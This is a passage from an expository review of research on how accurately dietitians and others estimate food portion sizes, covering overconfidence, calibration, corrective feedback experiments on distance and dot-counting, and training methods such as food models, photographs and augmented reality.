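Five people are too few to say much about two professions, and the task tested skill with a tool more than skill by eye. But it did reveal specific mistakes by the dietitians, who did not always pull the mesh tightly around the food and sometimes entered the wrong plate or bowl size. They had received no direct feedback on the accuracy of their volumes in any of their earlier work with the meshes, so they could have repeated the same mistakes for years without noticing.

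### What experience adds by itself

"Experience" may mean years in the job, how often a person does the task, or how often they learn the true amount. A person can have a lot of one kind and little of another. A dietitian with twenty years in hospital management may rarely estimate a portion, and one who estimates portions every day may never see any of them weighed.

Howes and colleagues expected students with more years of training to judge portions better, but found no significant difference. They do cite limited evidence that dietitians with at least five years of practice can measure intake well from images. Fatehah and colleagues suggest that older professionals might have done better than their young sample, in which nobody had more than eight years of work experience, but they did not test this.

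Students who had interpreted food records more than 50 times were not reliably more accurate than those who had done it once or never, either. The most promising experiences involved handling measured food. Students who had taken a food preparation class had average errors about 16 percentage points smaller than those who had not. After adjusting for university, age, years of education and type of programme, the difference fell to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. Cooking at home from a recipe was associated with a large advantage before the adjustment, but the advantage disappeared afterwards. Measuring out a cup of rice and then seeing it on a plate may plausibly teach people something that reading food diaries does not, but this study is weak evidence for that.

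König, Ziesemer and Renner (2019), in *Quantifying Actual and Perceived Inaccuracy When Estimating the Sugar, Energy Content*, studied food journaling, the habit of recording what one eats. They showed 197 visitors to a public science evening at the University of Konstanz in Germany six foods under a plastic guard, including a quiche, a cheese sandwich and a muffin. The visitors estimated the size of each food in handfuls and grams, its sugar content in grams, and its calories. They also said whether they had ever kept a food diary or used a tracking app.

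People who had kept records were hardly more accurate than people who had not. The only significant difference was for the sugar in the sandwich, with a p-value of 0.049. There were 28 comparisons, covering four kinds of estimate for each of seven food items (a dip was scored separately), so at least one was likely to be significant by chance. The question also didn't distinguish someone who had tried an app for a week from someone who had kept a diary for years. König and colleagues think that people who keep records lack feedback. An app accepts "150 g of pasta" whether the bowl held 100 g or 250 g, so the person who typed it has no reason to adjust.

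Dietitians may still be better at keeping a food diary. *Energy intake and energy expenditure* (2002) had ten female dietitians and ten other women of similar age and weight record everything they ate for seven days. It compared the energy in those records with the energy each woman used, measured with doubly labelled water. In this method, a person drinks water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the rates at which the two leave the body show how much energy she burns. If her weight is stable, she must be eating about as much as she burns.

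The dietitians' records fell short by 223 kcal a day, about 10% of the energy they used, and the other women's by 429 kcal, about 19%. Because the shortfall was statistically significant only in the other women, the researchers concluded that dietitians report more accurately, but this pattern doesn't establish a difference between the groups. The standard errors were 116 and 142 kcal, so the difference of 206 kcal has a standard error of about 183 and could easily be due to chance.

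The study measures how completely people report what they eat. All the women weighed their food, so even a clear result would not have shown that dietitians judge portions well by eye. The women's records could fall short because they forgot a snack, left out something embarrassing or ate less during the week when they were keeping records.

### Do people know how accurate they are?

König and colleagues also asked their visitors to rate, from 1 (very accurate) to 6 (very inaccurate), how accurate they expected to be and, after the task, how accurate they thought they had been. The visitors were most confident about handfuls, less about weight, and least about sugar and calories.

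The visitors were right that sugar was hard to estimate. The quiche contained 1.7 g of sugar, but their average estimate was 17.9 g. For the sandwich, the average estimate was more than eleven times the true amount. On average they overestimated the sugar in every food, and at least 98% of them overestimated it in the quiche and the sandwich. Their weight estimates were closer, although they judged the 69 g muffin to weigh 122 g. Their calorie estimates were not consistently too high or too low. On average they underestimated the quiche by more than 100 kcal and the muffin by only 5 kcal. However, they had expected calories to be as hard to estimate as sugar.

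They had little idea of how well they had done individually. The correlations between a person's rating of their own accuracy and the size of their errors were 0.20 at most, which means that the ratings accounted for no more than 4% of the differences between people. Trying the task without being told the answers changed their confidence all the same. They became more confident in the handful method and less confident in the others. (The "correct" number of handfuls came from one experimenter's hand, so a visitor with large hands could be marked wrong for a sensible answer.)

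These were members of the public, and dietitians might be better at judging their own accuracy. A rating from 1 to 6 is also hard to check, because one person may call a 30% error "fairly accurate" and another may call it hopeless.

### Testing confidence with ranges

A stricter test is to have estimators give a range. For example, a dietitian might look at a mound of rice and say she is 90% sure that it weighs between 160 and 200 g. One answer proves little, since a 90% range should miss one time in ten. But over a hundred mounds, about 90 of her ranges should contain the true weight. The percentage that do is her **hit rate**, and if it is well below 90%, she is overconfident.

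People's 90% ranges usually contain the true value only 30% to 60% of the time, according to research reviewed in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). The dietitian's range of 20 g either side would contain it 38% of the time if she had no bias and her errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 g. To reach 90%, she would have to allow 66 g on each side of her best guess, a range of 114 to 246 g for the rice.

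McKenzie and colleagues tested whether experts do better by giving 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' 90% ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not reliable. On questions that asked for a quantity, experts did modestly better, 43% against 36%.

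On the percentage questions, the experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects on their hit rate roughly cancelled. Similarly, suppose a dietitian reduced the scatter in her estimates from 40 g to 20 g and also halved the width of her ranges. Her estimates would be twice as accurate, but her ranges would still contain the true weight only 38% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students predicted a hit rate of about 75% for experts and 48% for novices, which was nearly right for the novices but far too high for the experts.

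These experts knew a lot about their subject but did not regularly estimate such quantities. Evidence on people who do is mixed. In one study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, foreign exchange specialists predicted currency rates, and their 90% ranges contained the actual rate no more often than well-informed novices' ranges did. In another, auditors estimated account balances, and their 98% ranges contained the true figure 93% of the time. The researchers had given the auditors detailed training in probability and chances to revise their answers, so professional experience may not explain the result. *Are experts overconfident?*, a review across several disciplines, also found conflicting results and notes that researchers use "overconfident" in different senses, such as giving ranges that are too narrow or overrating one's chance of being right.

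Fatehah et al. and Howes et al. collected only one estimate for each portion, so their data cannot show whether the people who estimated 50 g of chicken at 83 g doubted that figure.

### Why the ranges come out too narrow

One reply to these findings is that people are answering a different question from the one the researchers asked. In ordinary conversation, a range is useful because it is narrow. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster argued in the 1990s that people who give or judge ranges care about being informative as well as being right. McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, but many people would still prefer the narrow one.

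Some evidence supports this argument. People give ranges of much the same width whether researchers ask for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence, as if they were ignoring the number. When asked afterwards how many of their ranges were right, they tend to give a figure between the confidence requested and their real hit rate, so they partly know that their "90%" ranges are right less than 90% of the time. In one experiment, ranges meant to be 80% certain held the true value 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57% when they gave the lower and upper ends in separate questions, which offer no reward for a narrow range.

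Paying people for honest ranges would be an obvious test, but the payment rule is hard to design. If researchers pay for every range that contains the true amount, people will make their ranges as wide as they can. If they pay for getting exactly nine ranges out of ten right, a clever participant can give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss.

People may not be making a reasoning error, as the reply argues, but their ranges still aren't safe to use. If a dietitian tells a patient that a meal contains between 40 and 50 g of carbohydrate, the patient can't tell whether she expects such a range to be right nine times out of ten or about half the time. The trade-off also explains only part of the problem, because 80% ranges that contain the true value 57% of the time are still too narrow.

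Widening every range by a fixed factor would help if everyone were equally overconfident. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently but thinks psychological methods might help a lot.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts who can judge their own accuracy. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), Murphy and Winkler studied four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver. The forecasters had an average of 26 years' experience and had been issuing forecasts with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain, for several years.

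Two of the forecasters gave 50% and 75% ranges for the day's high and low temperatures. Each first chose a temperature that he thought the actual one was equally likely to be above or below. He then divided the temperatures on each side of it into two equally likely parts, and divided the outer part again. His 50% range left a 25% chance on each side, and his 75% range left a 12.5% chance on each side. Over 132 forecasts, the actual temperature fell inside the 50% ranges 45.5% of the time and inside the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time.

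They achieved this with narrow 50% ranges, which averaged 6.2°F wide, compared with 14.8°F for ranges based only on past temperatures for the month.

The other two forecasters also started from a middle temperature, but then estimated the probability that the actual temperature would fall within a fixed band of 5°F or 9°F around it. Their estimates averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell within the bands 46% and 66% of the time. They had similar experience and worked in the same office, so experience alone did not protect them from overconfidence. Only two people used each method, so some of the difference could be personal, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how the question is asked matters for professionals as well as for the public.

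Even the successful pair barely widened their ranges for forecasts 24 hours ahead, though these are less certain than forecasts 12 hours ahead. Their 50% ranges for the 24-hour forecasts contained the actual value only 39% of the time. Murphy and Winkler also did not ask for 90% ranges, which people usually get most wrong.

According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, whereas some other kinds of experience make people more confident without making them more accurate. A forecaster gets clear feedback because he finds out the next day whether he was right, in the same units as his forecast. A dietitian who works from a patient's description of lunch is closer to the second situation, because the food is no longer there to weigh.

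She could still use the forecasters' method for a plate she can weigh afterwards. She would write down the weight of rice that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, then split the weights on each side of it into two equally likely parts. The two middle parts would make up her 50% range. If her best guess is 180 g and her scatter really is 40 g, that range should run from about 153 to 207 g, and about half of the mounds she weighs should fall outside it.

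## How feedback improves estimates: experiments on distance and number

If the dietitian weighs the rice after judging it, she learns how far off her best guess was and whether her range was wide enough. Learning the true value after giving an estimate is called corrective feedback. Some of the earliest experiments on it used distance, because researchers can measure a field once and then test many people on it.

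In 1954 the American psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her colleague R. Bergman asked people to estimate the distances to 18 targets. One group then made 90 more judgements and learned the true distance after each one, while a control group had no practice. Both groups then repeated the first test, and the group with feedback improved more. Taking the test twice can't explain the difference, since both groups did so, but it could have come from the practice, the feedback or both. The results for food diary keepers in Konstanz suggest that practice alone does little to improve estimates.

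### Learning a scale without seeing better

In a 1955 follow-up, Gibson and her colleagues taught people a scale of distances before testing them. The training made their absolute estimates (those given in units) more accurate and less variable. It did not help them tell which of two distances was longer.

Comparing two distances depends on visual perception, while estimating one in numbers also requires knowing what the units look like. The training seems to have improved only that knowledge. *Static Estimation of Vista-Space Egocentric Distance with Iterative Feedback* (Ciucurel and Iconaru, 2026) cites a similar result from a 2022 experiment by Haddara and Rahnev on other visual judgements, in which feedback reduced people's bias but did not change their sensitivity to what they saw.

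A person's estimates can become less scattered even if their eyesight gets no sharper. Suppose a dietitian is unsure what 100 g of rice looks like and pictures a small mound one day and a bigger one the next. She might call the same plate 240 g on Monday and 170 g on Thursday, even though it looks identical to her both times. A few weighed examples would give her a steady idea of 100 g and remove that part of her scatter. They would not help her tell a 180 g mound from a 190 g one if the two look the same to her.

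In *Task Constraints Affect Mapping From Approximate Number System Estimates to Symbolic Numbers*, Chesney and Matthews (2018) showed 31 American students arrays of 20 to 300 dots for a second and a half, too briefly to count. When the students estimated the number of dots, their median estimate rose by only about 33 for every 100 dots added, and they typically put 300 dots at about 112. The students also saw the same arrays paired with an array of 300 dots and gave the ratio between the two as a fraction. These answers rose almost exactly in step with the true ratio but were about five percentage points too high.

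On average, the students therefore judged relative size well but went wrong when they put numbers to it. Individual answers were still rough. When Chesney and Matthews converted the fractions back into dots, the answers had a standard deviation of about 46 dots at every array size, which is larger than that of the free estimates for small arrays and much smaller for large ones.

### How one example shifts every estimate

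If people judge relative size correctly and only their scale is off, a single known quantity might correct all their estimates at once. Véronique Izard and Stanislas Dehaene tested this in 2008, in a study that Yeo, Wilkey and Price (2019) describe in detail in *Malleability of mappings between Arabic numerals and approximate quantities*. Izard and Dehaene showed adults an example array of 25, 30 or 39 dots, but always told them that it held 30. The adults then estimated the number of dots in other arrays, which held from 9 to 100.

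People who saw 25 dots labelled "30" gave higher estimates, and people who saw 39 dots labelled "30" gave lower ones. This single example shifted estimates across the whole range. In Izard and Dehaene's model, a person senses a quantity as a point on a mental line, and a "response grid" assigns number words to segments of that line. An example moves or stretches the whole grid. Their data suggest that the example changes how people label quantities rather than how they perceive them, because people's ability to tell arrays apart stayed much the same.

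The same thing can happen with food. Suppose a dietitian's estimates of rice are all 30% too low. She judges four mounds and then weighs one of them, a 200 g mound that she had put at 140 g. She can now correct her estimates by multiplying them by 200/140, or about 1.43. The last column is for the case where she forgot to subtract the 60 g tub that held the rice and so believes that the mound weighs 260 g.

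| True weight (g) | Her estimate (g) | After a correct weighing (g) | After weighing the tub too (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 100 | 130 |
| 150 | 105 | 150 | 195 |
| 200 | 140 | 200 | 260 |
| 300 | 210 | 300 | 390 |

A single correct weighing removes her error, but a careless one makes her estimate every plate 30% too high instead of 30% too low.

Even a hint about the range can change people's estimates. The psychologists Jessica Sullivan and David Barner told people that the largest array they were about to see held 75, 375 or 750 dots, when it always held 350. Most people's estimates shifted towards the number they had heard, but estimates of 8 and 12 dots moved much less than those of 20 or more, perhaps because people know small numbers by sight.

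Individual responses vary more than the table shows. Between 70% and 90% of the adults in Sullivan and Barner's study responded to the false limit. In a similar test of 71 students by Yeo and colleagues, those whose estimates had been less consistent beforehand tended to shift more. One person's estimates could shift for some sizes and not others. A later example also doesn't always replace an earlier one. When Izard and Dehaene's participants returned for a second session with a different example, those whose second array was smaller than their first did not adjust to it. People who had first learned to call 39 dots "30" therefore kept their low estimates after seeing 30 dots correctly labelled.

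Facts about food can have a similar effect. Barbara Kreis, a psychologist at the University of Mannheim, distinguishes knowing the typical size and range of a set of values from knowing their order. Kreis (2025), *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, describes an experiment she ran with two colleagues on the sugar content of foods. People had an acceptable idea of which foods contained more sugar but greatly overestimated the amounts. After they learned the true values for some foods, their estimates improved for those foods and for others, but their ordering improved only for the foods whose values they had learned. Showing the amounts as sugar cubes as well did not help further.

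### When the slope is wrong too

A single weighing corrected all four mounds in the table because every estimate was too low by the same percentage, but it can't do this for someone whose estimates are compressed. Suppose a second dietitian also puts the 200 g mound at 140 g, but her estimates follow the power function with an exponent of 0.75. She could multiply all her estimates by 1.43, as the first dietitian did, or she could weigh a small mound and a large one and draw a straight line through the two results.

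| True weight (g) | Her estimate (g) | After weighing the 200 g mound (g) | After weighing the 100 g and 400 g mounds (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 119 | 100 |
| 200 | 140 | 200 | 212 |
| 400 | 235 | 336 | 400 |

Weighing the middle mound cuts her bias across the three from −81 g to −15 g, but she still underestimates the largest by 64 g (about 18 g of carbohydrate) and now overestimates the smallest. To correct the slope, she needs to weigh at least two portions of very different sizes.

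Distances show the same pattern. Ciucurel and Iconaru had 133 Romanian students look out of a first-floor window at three buildings 134, 575 and 1,463 m away. The students typed a distance into a phone app, which showed only "too short" or "too long", and they kept trying until they had the right answer. Their median first guesses were 160, 500 and 1,000 m, which is 19% too high for the nearest building and 32% too low for the farthest. A power function with an exponent of 0.77 passes within 10 m of all three medians.

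The students worked out the exact distances of the two nearer buildings before judging the farthest, yet still greatly underestimated its distance. Ciucurel and Iconaru conclude that feedback reduces compression without removing it, though they partly acknowledge that their design makes this hard to prove. Everyone judged the buildings in the same order and received feedback, so there is no way to know how large the error would have been without it. Feedback may even have increased the error. Most students overestimated the distance to the first building, and learning this may have led them to guess lower for the next two.

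The kind of feedback the app gave also matters, because a student could find 575 m by repeatedly halving the gap between the last answer that was too short and the last that was too long, without looking at the building again. Perfect halving would take about 8, 10 and 11 attempts for the three buildings, and the students took a median of 11, 11 and 16. They may have been searching for a number as much as learning to judge distance. Telling a dietitian only "too low" would have the same weakness, whereas "you said 140 g and it weighs 200 g" gives her the size of the error.

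In the last experiment in Kopiske and Franz (2018), *Comparing Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Number Lines*, 36 volunteers typed estimates for clouds of up to 200 dots. They completed 120 trials without feedback, 120 with a number shown after every answer, and another 120 without feedback. For a third of the volunteers the number was the true count, and for the others it was always 15 too high or 15 too low. The table gives the estimates from the straight lines that Kopiske and Franz fitted to all the volunteers' answers.

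| Dots shown | Before feedback | During feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 51 | 54 |
| 100 | 66 | 93 | 86 |
| 150 | 91 | 135 | 118 |

During feedback the slope of the line rose from 0.50 to 0.84, so compression nearly disappeared, but the slope fell back to 0.64 once feedback stopped. The remaining improvement was almost entirely a change of scale, because estimates were about 30% higher than at the start at all three sizes. The power functions that Kopiske and Franz fitted lead to the same conclusion. The exponent was 0.77 before feedback and 0.81 afterwards, so the volunteers had lost most of the correction for compression.

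The volunteers also judged dots by moving a mark along a bar, and feedback on one task did not affect their answers on the other. A dietitian who practises choosing the right photograph might therefore get no better at answering in grams. But this evidence is weak, because the false feedback had little measurable effect even within a single task, which made the experiment unlikely to detect carry-over between tasks.

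### How often to correct, and how long it lasts

Constant feedback may explain why part of the gain disappeared. While Kopiske and Franz's volunteers were getting feedback, each extra 100 dots in one cloud raised their estimate of the next by about 33, compared with 6 before feedback. The clouds came in random order, so the number of dots in one did not help predict the number in the next. The volunteers seem to have been relying on the number they had just seen, which they no longer had when the feedback ended.

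Researchers who study how people learn movements call this concern the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice, but that people can come to depend on it, so those who get it only some of the time may do better once it stops. The same plausibly applies to portions, but experiments that directly compare constant with occasional feedback are hard to find for estimates by eye. The labelled dots show that a person can adjust a whole scale after a single example, which suggests that the first few corrections matter most. The slope probably takes more corrections to fix, spread over small and large amounts.

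The effects of feedback can outlast the session. In *Distance estimation with night vision goggles: a little feedback goes a long way* (1999), observers wearing the goggles estimated distances of 7.6 to 64 m between marked positions in an open field at night. They then made more estimates and learned the measured distance after each, some from standing height and others from 2.3 m higher up. Afterwards they estimated without feedback again, either immediately, a week later or both times. Their estimates had improved, and the average improvement lasted at least a week.

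The researchers were thinking of helicopter pilots, who need to judge their clearance and height while hovering. A week is short compared with a pilot's or a dietitian's career, and an average can hide people whose estimates got worse again. The benefit of learning facts about a subject may last longer. Kreis reports that after people learn a few true values, such as the populations of some countries, their general sense of scale tends to stay better for extended periods, while their ability to put items in order usually improves only briefly. Remembering that Spain has 48 million people is easier than remembering how 200 g of rice looks, so this is only indirect evidence about portions.

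### What everyday experience needs in order to teach

In all these experiments, people were given true values that somebody had measured. At work, people often have to learn without that help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied the skill of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an expert's quick judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate, and that it can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

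James Shanteau, another psychologist, had compared professions along these lines in 1992. He found that livestock judges, grain inspectors and soil judges, who all inspect things that stay still, judged well, while stockbrokers and court judges did poorly. Nurses and physicians appeared in both groups because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A dietitian could likewise be excellent at spotting a poor diet and mediocre at estimating a portion's weight in grams.

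Some foods are fairly predictable by eye. A bigger mound of boiled rice nearly always weighs more, and its density doesn't vary much if the cook uses the same recipe. Appearance is a weaker guide to a casserole, which can be mostly potato or mostly meat under the same surface. An estimator who gets feedback on one casserole's carbohydrate may learn little about the next, because the difference between them isn't visible.

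Her work usually fails the feedback condition, since she may judge thousands of plates without seeing one weighed. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call a learning environment **kind** if feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the judgement it concerns, and **wicked** if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. Their example of misleading feedback is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease.

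A dietitian can get misleading feedback too. Suppose she tells a patient that a meal contains 50 g of carbohydrate when it contains 65 g, and the patient's blood sugar stays on target. She may take this as proof that her estimate was right, but a long walk or an insulin ratio that was too strong for him may have offset the error.

Even accurate feedback can teach the wrong lesson if it covers only some cases. Hogarth and colleagues trace many errors to a systematic mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they use what they have learned. A hospital dietitian might know the weights of the kitchen's standard servings, say 150 to 200 g of rice, and then advise people who serve themselves 400 g at home. Seeing more hospital trays would not help, because none of them holds a portion that large.

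Hogarth and colleagues suggest deliberately creating kind learning environments where they don't exist. For a dietitian, that could mean regularly weighing plates after she judges them, and including portions much larger and smaller than usual.

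## Teaching people to estimate portions

Many nutrition courses have students estimate portions and then get corrected, which is the practice a dietitian would get from weighing plates after judging them. The courses differ in what students look at and how precise the correction is. Hooper, McMahon and Probst (2019), in *The Role of Various Forms of Training on Improved Accuracy*, searched seven databases for studies of such training and found thirteen with a usable comparison, eight of them on university students. Training made estimates more accurate in the short term (about four weeks), and people needed repeated training to keep the skill.

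Hooper and her co-authors favour food models, or several tools used together, over computer programs. Researchers had tested the programs only on the general public. The programs did no better than other tools, and sometimes worse, and they tended to turn underestimates into overestimates. The thirteen studies calculated accuracy in different ways, so the review gives no overall figure for how much training helps, and estimates of the gain have to come from individual trials.

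### Judging real food, then weighing it

The most direct method is to estimate portions of real food and then learn their weight. In *A short training program improves the accuracy of portion-size estimates*, Arroyo, Martínez de la Pera and colleagues (2007) used this method to train 90 second-year nutrition students at the University of the Basque Country in Spain, none of whom had estimated portions before. The three-hour session covered 57 foods.

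For the first half-hour, without seeing any food, the students learned the standard units and wrote down what they thought a portion of each food weighed. For the next hour and a half they looked at the real foods, handled them and estimated each weight, and the trainers gave the true weight after every answer. In the last hour they served out what they considered a household measure, such as a cupful or a slice, and weighed it. A week later they estimated the foods again, in different amounts and without touching them.

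The table shows their median error as a percentage of the true weight, ignoring whether they guessed too high or too low. "Shapeless" foods, such as rice, salad and sliced fruit, form a heap or take the shape of their container. Nutrition researchers call them amorphous.

| Stage | All 57 foods | Solid (43) | Shapeless (12) | Liquid (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the food | 66% | 64% | 70% | 46% |
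| Seeing the food, during training | 64% | 51% | 64% | 41% |
| One week later | 53% | 50% | 61% | 32% |

Other researchers quote this result as a fall from 64% to 53%. The 64% is hard to reconcile with the rest of its row. It is as high as the figure for the worst type of food, yet most of the foods were solids, at 51%. If the figures for the separate types are right, most of the improvement came from being able to see the food. The week after training then added about one percentage point for solids, three for shapeless foods and nine for liquids (only milk and oil).

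The students kept overestimating. Their median signed error was +21% before they saw the food, +26% during training and +24% a week later. This lasting bias is surprising, because feedback in the experiments with dots mainly corrected people's scale. One possible reason is that every food needs its own scale. The 57 foods came in 125 shapes, and if the students judged all of them in that hour and a half, they had about 43 seconds for each. Arroyo and colleagues suspect that the training was too short. They also had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the test again.

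In *The Effects of Caloric Education, Trial-by-Trial Feedback, and their Interaction*, Rizk and Treat had college-aged women estimate the calories in pictures of unhealthy foods. Feedback after each answer improved their estimates on two tasks, while teaching them about calories did not. Estimating calories requires knowing the food as well as judging its size, so the result may not apply fully to estimating grams, but it supports spending class time on practice with feedback rather than on lectures.

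### Food models, cups and hands

Plastic food models let a class practise without cooking. Learners study a replica of a known portion and later judge real food against their memory of it, which gives less exact feedback than weighing the food. Ho and colleagues cite two studies of this training by Bolland and colleagues. People without the training had average errors, ignoring direction, of 92% and 94% of the true amount, compared with 66% and 59% for people with it.

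Weber (1993), in the University of Arizona doctoral dissertation *Effects of training on portion size estimation*, trained women aged 28 to 42 with both food models and real food. The women estimated each item and then measured it, using household measures such as cups and dimensions such as length and thickness. Taking a test before training can itself teach people something, so Weber used a Solomon four-group design, which shows whether the training works without the first test. The 66 women were randomly divided into two trained and two untrained groups, and only one group of each kind took the first test. This design was stronger than that of most portion studies.

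The trained women were significantly more accurate overall, whether or not the score took the direction of the errors into account. The gain came from shapeless foods and solids estimated in cups. Weber ran fourteen analyses, and at the usual 5% threshold one would expect 0.7 of them to look significant by chance. The p-values for shapeless foods were below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that result. The journal version, *Multimethod training increases portion-size estimation accuracy* (Weber, Tinsley and colleagues, 1997), appeared four years later.

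People who learn to estimate portions in cups need to know which cup they are using. *The international food unit* lists a traditional Japanese cup of 180 ml, a modern Japanese one of 200 ml, an American one of about 237 ml, a metric one of 250 ml and an imperial one of 285 ml. If someone learned on a 200 ml cup and reported to a colleague who assumed 250 ml, the colleague's figure would be 25% too high, even if the original estimate was perfect.

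Hands are a convenient measure because, unlike cups, they are always available. *Use Of Portion Size Estimation Aids For High-Energy-Dense Snack Foods* describes a course that taught college students to judge sweet and savoury snacks in handfuls and other hand gestures. Students who took the course became more accurate than those who did not. The accuracy of a handful estimate depends on how well learners know what their own hands hold, so it helps to weigh one or two handfuls of each snack before relying on them.

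*Can Augmented Reality be Used as a Portion Size Estimation Aid Tool?* (2025), a pilot trial, compared four teaching tools. Researchers tested 43 dietetics students on ten foods, gave each a ten-minute lesson with one randomly assigned tool, and tested them again. Augmented reality places a virtual object, here a three-dimensional model of a food, in the user's view of their real surroundings.

| Tool | Change in foods judged within 10% | Change in foods judged within 20% | Enjoyment (out of 10) |
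|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | +0.7 | +1.2 | 4.1 |
| Text and pictures | −1.1 | −1.9 | 5.6 |
| Food models | +1.5 | +2.0 | 7.0 |
| Augmented reality | +0.1 | +0.8 | 7.9 |

Students enjoyed augmented reality most but improved most with the physical models. With about eleven people in each group, the ranking could easily change in a larger trial. The students who had pictures got worse after their lesson. Ten minutes of illustrated text is unlikely to have done harm, so the drop probably reflects how much scores on ten foods vary by chance.

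### Photographs and digital models

Practising with photographs suits dietitians who will later judge meals from pictures on patients' phones. At Taipei Medical University, Ho and colleagues added this practice to a year-long kitchen course in 2018–19. Students weighed foods and photographed them from directly above and at about 45 degrees, with a marker of known size beside the plate. At home they estimated the portions from the photographs, then presented their estimates in the next class, where a teacher corrected them. They also took four online practice tests.

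Between the end of the first semester and the end of the second, the share of estimates within 10% of the true calories rose from 23% to 32%, and the share within 20% rose from 38% to 59%. The median error, ignoring direction, fell from 27% to 16%. But the two exams used different foods. The first included sweet corn, sweet potato and buttered toast, and the second mostly dumplings, noodle soups and boxed meals. There was no control group, so the later exam may have been easier.

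Five dishes from the practice tests came up again in the final exam with the same calorie counts, which allows a rough check. For four of them (dumplings, wonton noodles, beef noodles and a pork sandwich), the share of estimates within 10% averaged 31% in both the practice tests and the exam. For the fifth, a boxed pork meal, it rose from 20% to 57%. The students had already had some training when they took the practice tests, so they could have improved before then, but the gain on these dishes is much less impressive than the overall figures.

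Training taught the students to notice hidden ingredients. Between the end of the first semester and the final exam, the share who identified the batter on fried food rose from 4% to 62%, and the share who identified cooking oil rose from 46% to 91%. Estimating the amounts was harder, and even after a year only 16% of their estimates for these ingredients were within 10% of the correct amount, up from 5%.

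Ho and colleagues also report that the 14 weakest students cut their errors from 47% to 25%. Some of that improvement would have happened without training, because people selected for a poor score on one test were partly unlucky and tend to do better on the next.

The next year's course added three-dimensional models, which the teachers made from videos that circled the food and which students could turn and enlarge on a screen. Ho, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Virtual Nutrition*, report that 65 students took the course, which moved online in the second semester because of the pandemic. After nine months, the share of estimates within 10% had risen from 19% to 42.9%, compared with 32% for the earlier class.

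The researchers suggest that the three-dimensional models explain the advantage over the earlier class. But the two cohorts judged different foods, one of them after its classes had moved online, and neither course had an untrained control group. Results from within the second cohort are evidence against the explanation. In the first semester, its students judged the same foods from photographs and from three-dimensional models, and 19.4% and 19.3% of their estimates, respectively, were within 10%.

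Easier foods don't seem to fully explain the rise from 19% to 42.9%. The share of estimates within 10% rose from 25% to 63% for noodles, from 19% to 86% for chicken and from 6% to 43% for sweet potato, although the dishes and portions were not identical.

In the final exam, the students probably recognised a standard serving of rice and wrote down a value they had memorised. Of their rice estimates, 95% were within 10% of the correct value, and half of all the rice estimates were between 2% too low and exactly right. The Malaysian professionals' estimates of rice were far more scattered, and the students are unlikely to have become that much better at judging by eye. The course taught them to count in exchanges, Taiwan's standard serving units, and they could practise with the online models all semester.

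Recognising standard servings is useful in a hospital or a restaurant chain that serves them, but it helps less with a patient who fills his own bowl. For dumplings, the same students were within 10% of the actual amount only 6% of the time and underestimated by a median of 53%.

Augmented reality has had mixed results elsewhere too. *Evaluating augmented reality for ‘real life’ teaching of food portion concepts* tested how accurately nutrition students judged ten food images with and without a tool. Accuracy improved by 12.2% with augmented reality and 11.6% with an online tool, and fell by 1.7% with a printed-style infographic. Only 26 students finished, and adding augmented reality to an ordinary online tool made a negligible improvement.

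Matalenas (2019), in *Food Portion Estimation*, tested which virtual shapes best help people estimate portions. In one experiment, people judged better with a single solid shape than with the same volume broken into components. In another, they performed best and learned most when familiar objects served as reference points. The first result doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to judge a meal in parts, because a plate already contains separate foods, whereas the components in the experiment came from dividing a single volume.

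### Matching drills

Some behaviour analysts teach portion size through matching drills. Typically, the learner sees a sample, such as half a cup of rice on a plate, picks the matching item from several options, and immediately finds out whether she was right. She might learn to match the label "½ cup" to a filled measuring cup and, separately, to food on a plate. If she can then match the cup to the plate without being taught to, the three have become interchangeable for her, which psychologists call **stimulus equivalence**.

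The feedback is only "right" or "wrong", but the learner picks from a short list, so she learns more from "wrong" than someone who may name any number learns from "too low". But this method teaches her categories. The graduate students in *Improving Portion-Size Estimation* (2015) successfully learned portions of a quarter, a half and one cup through drills, but a person who knows only those sizes would still need another method for three-quarters of a cup.

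Hausman, Borrero and colleagues (2014), in *Improving accuracy of portion-size estimations through a stimulus equivalence paradigm*, used drills with nine undergraduates. The students' unaided estimates became more accurate, and the improvement was still there a week later. *A review on equivalence-based procedures to teach food-portion estimation skills* (2023) found seven such studies since 2010. All the participants in these studies learned new matches between foods and measuring aids. Only three studies reported data on whether the trainers had followed the procedure.

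### Why heaps are hardest

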